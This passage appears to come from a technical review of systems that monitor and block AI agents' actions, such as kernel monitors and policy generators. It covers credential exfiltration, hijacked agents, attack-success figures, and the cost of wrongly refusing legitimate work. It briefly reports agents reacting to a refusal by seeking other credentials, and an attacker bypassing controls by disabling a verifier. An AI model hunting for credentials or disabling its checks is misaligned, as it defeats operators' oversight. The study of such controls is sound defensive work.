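ContractWarden would stop the key from leaving in the agent's next message to its model provider over an already open connection. Connection Escrow would need its optional content check to do this, and ActPlane doesn't check that send.

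### Decisions that depend on intent

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out requirements for systems that control agents' actions. According to the specification, some actions are always forbidden, such as contacting a known malicious address, and a kernel monitor can enforce these bans well. Other decisions depend on what the user asked for. For example, deleting database records is normally dangerous, but reasonable if the user asked the agent to clear test data.

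Errico argues that a kernel monitor can't make such decisions alone because it has no access to the user's request or the agent's reasoning. It also can't determine whether it has enough information to decide. The specification therefore treats kernel monitoring as a backstop for a system with access to this context, and bars vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

The objection is right that a kernel monitor can't determine intent, because of the semantic gap. In the deployment example, the unknown host might belong to a new customer whose website the user had asked the agent to update. But a kernel monitor can detect whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files, contrary to what Errico suggests. ContractWarden and ActPlane record such reads and can refuse later connections, provided that someone has identified the sensitive files.

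Of the four projects, only Connection Escrow's paper discusses AARM, but three of the designs offer a partial answer:

- **ContractWarden** asks a person to set limits before the task. Cui and colleagues don't claim that the person will choose correctly or that the system can judge the agent's plan.
- **ActPlane** has an agent turn the user's request and the project's instructions into rules. The kernel then applies those rules without having to interpret the request.
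- **Connection Escrow** leaves the decision to the verifier, which an operator could connect to a person or a more capable policy system. The verifier's standard record identifies the process and destination but doesn't include the user's request, so the operator would have to supply it.

Vigil's fixed lists fit the actions that Errico says a kernel monitor can handle.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how software could derive rules from the user's request. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model writes a policy using only the user's prompt and the tools' documentation. If the user asks for a refund, the policy can require the agent to read the payment history first, and can then allow it to pay only the original sender and only the original amount.

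Across four models, agents using Sapien completed a few percentage points fewer tasks than unrestricted agents. When the agent was assumed to be fully hijacked, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on one benchmark and 62 to 85 per cent on another with longer tasks. But Sapien, like Prempti, checks tool calls, so it could approve the deployment script without detecting the tampered package inside it. A kernel monitor could cover that gap if it were given the destinations that the request allows.

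### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Wrongly blocking an action interrupts the agent's task immediately, perhaps leaving a deployment half finished, and someone may then have to find out which rule caused the failure. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time but lets the agent carry on.

One way to decide whether to block is to compare the expected costs. Let q be the share of a rule's matches that are real attacks, H the cost of a successful theft and C the cost of refusing legitimate work. If a refusal prevents the whole loss and an alert comes too late to prevent any of it, blocking is worthwhile when

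q × H > (1 − q) × C

In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, q was 0.89 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At that value, a theft has to do more than about 111 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal to justify blocking. If each wrongful refusal wastes 15 minutes of a developer's time, the harm from a theft has to be equivalent to more than about 28 hours of work.

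The theft of a cloud administrator's key could easily cost more than that, so blocking can make sense even when most matches are false. But the same detector would interrupt about 100 legitimate sessions a day, and developers might respond by turning blocking off. An operator has more reason to block access to a few valuable credentials than to block every action that a detector flags as unusual.

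The harm a block does also depends on how the agent responds. An agent can't tell from an `EPERM` error which rule it broke, and it can mistake a reset connection for a network fault. In the ActPlane tests, agents changed course to follow the rule in 31 per cent of detected violations when they received only a generic refusal, and in 98 per cent when they received an explanation. Errico warns that an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for other credentials, so a wrongful refusal could lead to more suspicious behaviour.

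Explanations can also cause errors. ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 legitimate cases with explanations, but in only one without them. Many of the 18 were therefore probably warnings that distracted the agent, not refused calls. Such a warning does less harm than a refusal because the agent can still finish the task. Of the rule clauses that the team's translation agent wrote for real projects, 66 per cent only warned, 29 per cent blocked the action and 5 per cent killed the process.

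Enforcement doesn't always reduce the agent's success. On 21 coding tasks chosen because ActPlane could check some of their requirements, its rules and explanations raised the score for implementation and testing by 9.7 points. Some of the rules required useful steps such as running tests, so the gain doesn't show that refusing actions for security reasons improves an agent's work.

A system that refuses by default can also stop legitimate work when part of it fails. In one of Gopalakrishna's tests, the verifier was offline and the interceptor refused a connection that the rules allowed. If the interceptor approved connections during such a failure, an attacker could bypass the control by disabling the verifier.

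Asking a person about uncertain cases can prevent some wrongful refusals, but Errico warns that too many requests make the system unusable. AARM requires the system to refuse the action if nobody answers in time. It also requires any action that depends on the pending one to wait, so one unanswered question can delay the rest of the task.
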